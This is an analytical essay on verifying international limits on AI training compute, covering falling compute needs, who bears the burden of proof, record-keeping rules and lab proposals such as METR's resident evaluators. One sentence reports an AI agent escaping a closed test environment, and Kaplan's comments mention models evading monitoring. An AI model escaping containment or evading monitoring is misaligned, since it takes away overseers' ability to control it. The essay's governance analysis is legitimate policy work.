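After a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start. The draft treaty does not require states to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. A state could then comply with every limit, and prove it, while training models that the limits were meant to prevent.

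The rate of decline is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. For runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or a little under two a year. At that rate, the gap between the draft's two limits would close in about seven years instead of four.

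Those runs were 100,000 times smaller than the draft's main limit, so the result may not apply at that scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. For runs of 10^24 FLOP, Patel and Han's figure may therefore be too low, and estimates from the largest runs may be too high. A low limit might stay useful for longer than progress at the leading companies would suggest.

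Evidence from November 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's record of its models' loss after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and it falls as the predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

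Compute needs are not necessarily falling seven times as fast, because loss also improves when a company uses more computation, which a FLOP limit would still control. Only gains in efficiency weaken the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once while also using more computation.

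If gw is right, the recent pace may not last. Even so, two years of delayed research would have made training more efficient, so a limit set before the jump would have lost much of its value within months. An agreement would need a way to respond quickly. The draft would let its technical director lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

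Lowering the limit keeps it relevant but makes compliance harder to prove. Less chip time can go unaccounted for, and inspectors have to find smaller hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the limit fell. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would stay effective longer, because inspectors would already know about each chip.

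To slow the decline, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. States would then have to prove another negative, that nobody had done this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses checks on training data and on what people ask existing models to do, but its checks on declared chips rely on a known owner who cooperates. The draft adds interviews and monitoring of researchers' employment, much as UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the employment records of its former weapons scientists. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. States could keep track of that many people, but their research would leave far less physical evidence than a data centre does.

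Pachocki proposes that companies base common limits partly on loss, which would account for better methods as well as more computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for the rival company Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss is also harder to verify, because inspectors can measure it only on a model that someone gives them, while they can check a FLOP limit by monitoring chips, without seeing the model.

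## Who should have to prove compliance with limits on AI training

Better tools would reduce but not eliminate doubts about AI training, so the states that write an agreement must decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. They could put the burden of proof on whoever alleges a violation, or entirely on the state or developer being inspected. They could also divide it, requiring the state or developer to keep and produce certain records and the inspectors to prove anything else.

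### Three ways to place the burden

International courts usually make the accuser prove its case, which protects the innocent from impossible demands. No state could show that nobody in the country has a forbidden model on a hard drive. The rule also protects secrets, because a company that does not have to prove its compliance can keep its models and chip count from foreign inspectors. Its main weakness is that the accused controls almost all the evidence. A developer could train a forbidden model and erase the logs, leaving the accuser with no evidence. A closed data centre would also offer much less circumstantial evidence than the Albanian coast did in the Corfu Channel case.

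The best argument for putting the whole burden on the state or developer is that it knows what its chips did and can record it as they run, while an inspector who arrives later cannot reconstruct what happened. A cheat would also gain nothing by erasing the logs, since any gap would count against it. But a state that lost its logs by accident would be treated as if it had destroyed them. After a state had accounted for its declared chips, its rivals could also ask about undeclared ones and then about copies of models, until even an honest state had no more evidence to give.

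Each answer could also reveal a secret of the state or developer. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own draft treaty. Even a single measurement can help competitors. Mowshowitz quotes Jakub Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave rivals a clearer picture of where the company stood. If doubt alone obliged a developer to reveal more, a rival could collect secrets by claiming to have doubts.

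Under a divided burden, a state or developer that could not produce the specified records for its declared chips would be in breach of its duty to keep records. The inspectors would still have to prove any prohibited training, hidden site or secret copy. Each side would have to prove only what it realistically can, and an honest state would know when it had done enough. Because the obvious way to cheat would be to keep perfect records at the declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere, inspectors would need good intelligence and a right to enter suspected sites. A divided burden would reduce the secrecy problem but not remove it, because the logs would contain code and data.

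### Three invented cases

The table shows how each arrangement would handle three disputes.

| Case | Accuser has the burden | State or developer has the burden | Divided burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory deleted a model and its logs before the agreement took effect | Laboratory wins unless a copy or a witness turns up | Laboratory loses and cannot recover | Deletion is no breach; inspectors must prove that a copy exists |
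| A data centre has a month of missing records | Data centre wins unless other evidence turns up | Data centre counts as having trained a forbidden model | Data centre has failed to keep records; inspectors must prove any training |
| A state denies having an undeclared site | State wins unless the accuser has good evidence | State cannot win | State must open any place the accuser names; the accuser must prove the rest |

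Suppose the laboratory deleted its model to free up storage, six months before the agreement banned models of that kind. The divided burden gives the fairest result, because nobody had told the laboratory to keep the logs. It would still have to hand over whatever survived, such as electricity bills and the names of its staff. But laboratories that saw an agreement coming could delete everything the week before. Governments could prevent most of this by ordering laboratories to preserve their records as soon as negotiations began. The timing of a deletion is also evidence, because a laboratory that deletes a model the night before the signing is more likely to be hiding something than one that deleted it two years earlier.

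Suppose the data centre with the missing month has 10,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. That is 1% of a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could treat the gap as a minor fault. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the gap could hide a training run ten times the limit.

An operator whose training records are missing may blame a fire. If the accuser has the burden of proof, any cheat can escape by burning its records. If the operator has the burden, one that loses its records by accident is treated as if it had carried out a forbidden training run. Dividing the burden avoids both results, but the penalty for missing records is hard to set. If it is much milder than the penalty for forbidden training, a cheat will choose to lose the records. If the two penalties are equal, an honest operator that loses its records is no better off than if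 it had the full burden.

A second copy of the logs, stored elsewhere, would make missing records stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose 1% of operators cheat in a given year. An honest operator with one copy has a 1% chance of losing it, while a cheat has a 50% chance of making it disappear. A cheat is then 50 times as likely to have missing logs, so a loss raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 34%. With two copies, an honest operator's chance of losing both falls to 0.01% if the risks are independent. If a cheat could still destroy both 10% of the time, a cheat would be 1,000 times as likely to have missing logs, and a loss would raise the probability of cheating to about 91%. States could then punish missing records severely while punishing very few honest operators. Encryption would keep the second copy secret from whoever stored it, but the operator would also need spare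 copies of the key, since a cheat could claim to have lost the key instead.

In the dispute over the undeclared site, the accuser may have satellite images or an informant that it will not reveal. The state cannot prove that there is no secret data centre anywhere on its territory, but it can let inspectors into a particular building. Under a divided burden, the state would have to do so once the accuser named a place. If the accuser could say only that the site was somewhere in the mountains, it would have to keep looking.

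The state might refuse an inspection because the building is a missile base, so the refusal would be weak evidence of hidden chips, just as refusals at Saddam's palaces were weak evidence of hidden weapons. Inspectors could offer a narrower check, covering only the power supply, the cooling and any racks of chips. Refusing that check should count as a breach of the duty to give access. Accusers could also abuse the system to spy on military sites. A yearly limit on inspection requests would discourage this, but it should not be too strict, because sincere accusations will often be wrong, as most foreign tips about Iraq were.

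### Rules that answer Iraq's failures

Dividing the burden of proof would not by itself have saved Iraq, because Iraq had no agreed list of records to keep and expected to suffer for anything it confessed. An agreement on AI could address both problems in advance, though a party determined to cheat could exploit most of the remedies.

States could start with a baseline declaration of their chips, sites and large models, then have perhaps a year to correct it without penalty. Iraq had no such period, and its admissions in 1995 made inspectors more suspicious. Other governments might still treat each correction as proof of bad faith, and a cheat could correct only what others had already discovered. After the year ended, an official who noticed an honest mistake would again have a reason to hide it. Voluntary corrections should therefore always have milder consequences than omissions that inspectors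 find. Staff would also need protection from their own superiors, as Rihab Taha's frightened team did in Iraq.

A duty to keep records has to begin before anyone knows which records will matter. South Africa's uranium accounts helped inspectors because staff had kept them much longer than required, so AI developers should probably keep training logs for as long as the agreement lasts. However, the logs a developer keeps may be false. A complete archive of how a company trains its models would also be a target for theft, and could help the thief carry out training that the agreement prohibits.

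The draft treaty already forbids states to destroy chips on their own, and the same rule could cover models and logs. But developers routinely save and discard many intermediate versions of a model during training, and inspectors could not attend every deletion, so the rule would have to cover only large finished models and the required logs. Developers would also have to keep a dangerous model until an inspector arrived, which would give someone time to steal it, and the rule would not reveal any other copies.

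The inspectors in Iraq had no written test for closing an issue. An agreement on AI training could include one, under which a gap in the logs is closed if the unexplained computation is below a tenth of the limit or if power and network records support the operator's account. Under the first condition, the missing month would be closed if the limit were 10^27 FLOP but not if it were 10^24. The threshold should apply to the total unexplained computation across all gaps, because an operator could otherwise cheat by keeping each gap just below it. Eleven gaps of 9.5% of the limit, for example, would each pass but together exceed the limit. UNSCOM's objection to finite lists still applies, so closing an issue should settle only that issue, and inspectors should be able to reopen it if they find new evidence.

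A state also needs to know what it will gain by complying. The United States could veto any sanctions relief for Iraq. An AI agreement could instead lift restrictions automatically once the listed issues were closed, unless a majority voted to keep them. A data centre could then switch its chips back on or buy new ones. This rule would sometimes reward a state that was merely good at passing the tests. It also could not stop a powerful government from punishing the state for something else, for example by refusing to sell it chips.

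Responses to doubt should be graded, because mild measures are justified at a much lower probability of cheating than severe ones. If a week's shutdown of a data centre does 1 unit of harm and missing a violation does 19, then under the decision rule used earlier for war, the shutdown is justified when the probability of a violation is above 5%. Inspectors could begin with written questions, then move to special inspections, a supervised shutdown and finally sanctions. This sequence could be too slow for a large site, which could exceed a low limit within hours, so the shutdown might have to come before the questions there.

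### Where current proposals put the burden

For declared chips, Scher and colleagues put the burden of proof on the owner, who must switch the chips off if inspectors lack assurance of compliance, even if nobody has evidence of a violation. This is easier to defend than the burden on Iraq, because the owner can always comply by switching the chips off and losing some computing time. But switching them off would not show what they had done earlier, such as during the missing month. For undeclared chips, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would have to do much of the work.

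The draft handles the standard of proof less well. Scher and colleagues want the parties to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", and they give special weight to independent checks by the United States and China. That is realistic, since neither country would accept an agreement it could not check for itself. But a government can always say it is not satisfied, as the United States did with Iraq.

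In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman put the burden of proof on developers. They want limits, which could loosen over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). A developer that could not show this would have to wait. This is harder to show, in one respect, than a claim about past training, because it concerns how a more capable model will behave.

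*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Resolution 1441, by contrast, named the inspectors. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh, since OpenAI presented it as a starting point and says it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. But a developer that judges its own safeguards has no real burden of proof, because it doesn't have to convince anyone else.

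Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea of common limits but thought this measure had serious flaws. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Reinforcement learning accounts for this mismatch between loss and capability. Some of his figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

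Kaplan also argued that developers could, with almost no effort, make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A developer with the burden of proof would therefore have to show both that it was within the limit and that it had measured the loss honestly. He expected a cap on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways nobody intended. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

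Evidence from models that anyone can download supports part of this criticism. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of other models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be true for the leading companies, especially if a cap gave them a reason to work more on later stages of training.

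A high FLOP limit has a similar problem. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could easily prove that those models complied with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but people would learn little from the proof about how dangerous the models were.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) comes closer to dividing the burden of proof. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Anthropic already gives figures for how it allocates its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let outside evaluators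 monitor that allocation.

The auditor would also need to know which work counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as restricted than let restricted work through, so doubtful cases would go against the developer. They want a definition simple enough for experts to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they exclude some work so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety. Deciding doubtful cases against the developer is reasonable here because the developer can find out in advance how the auditor will classify a project.

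Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposes dividing the work of proof, though for companies under national law rather than for states. Companies would assess their own risks and give outsiders access to test their claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development.

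The speed limit would be easier to verify than a promise that a model is safe. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. A company would have to show only that it did not use one known model for one kind of work between two dates. That still means proving a negative, but a limited one that good logs of the model's use could support.

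Anthropic began testing the idea of resident evaluators in October 2026. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's published conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and gives information on computing and training as examples of what is commercially sensitive. Anyone checking a limit on training would need that information most.

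The first report from this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much can remain secret. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

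Readers of the report therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is easier when the evaluator has no financial stake in the company. A similar arrangement between states would need evaluators that both governments trusted. The Chinese government would be unlikely to take American evaluators' word that an American company had complied without seeing the evidence, and the US government would probably respond the same way to Chinese evaluators vouching for a Chinese company.
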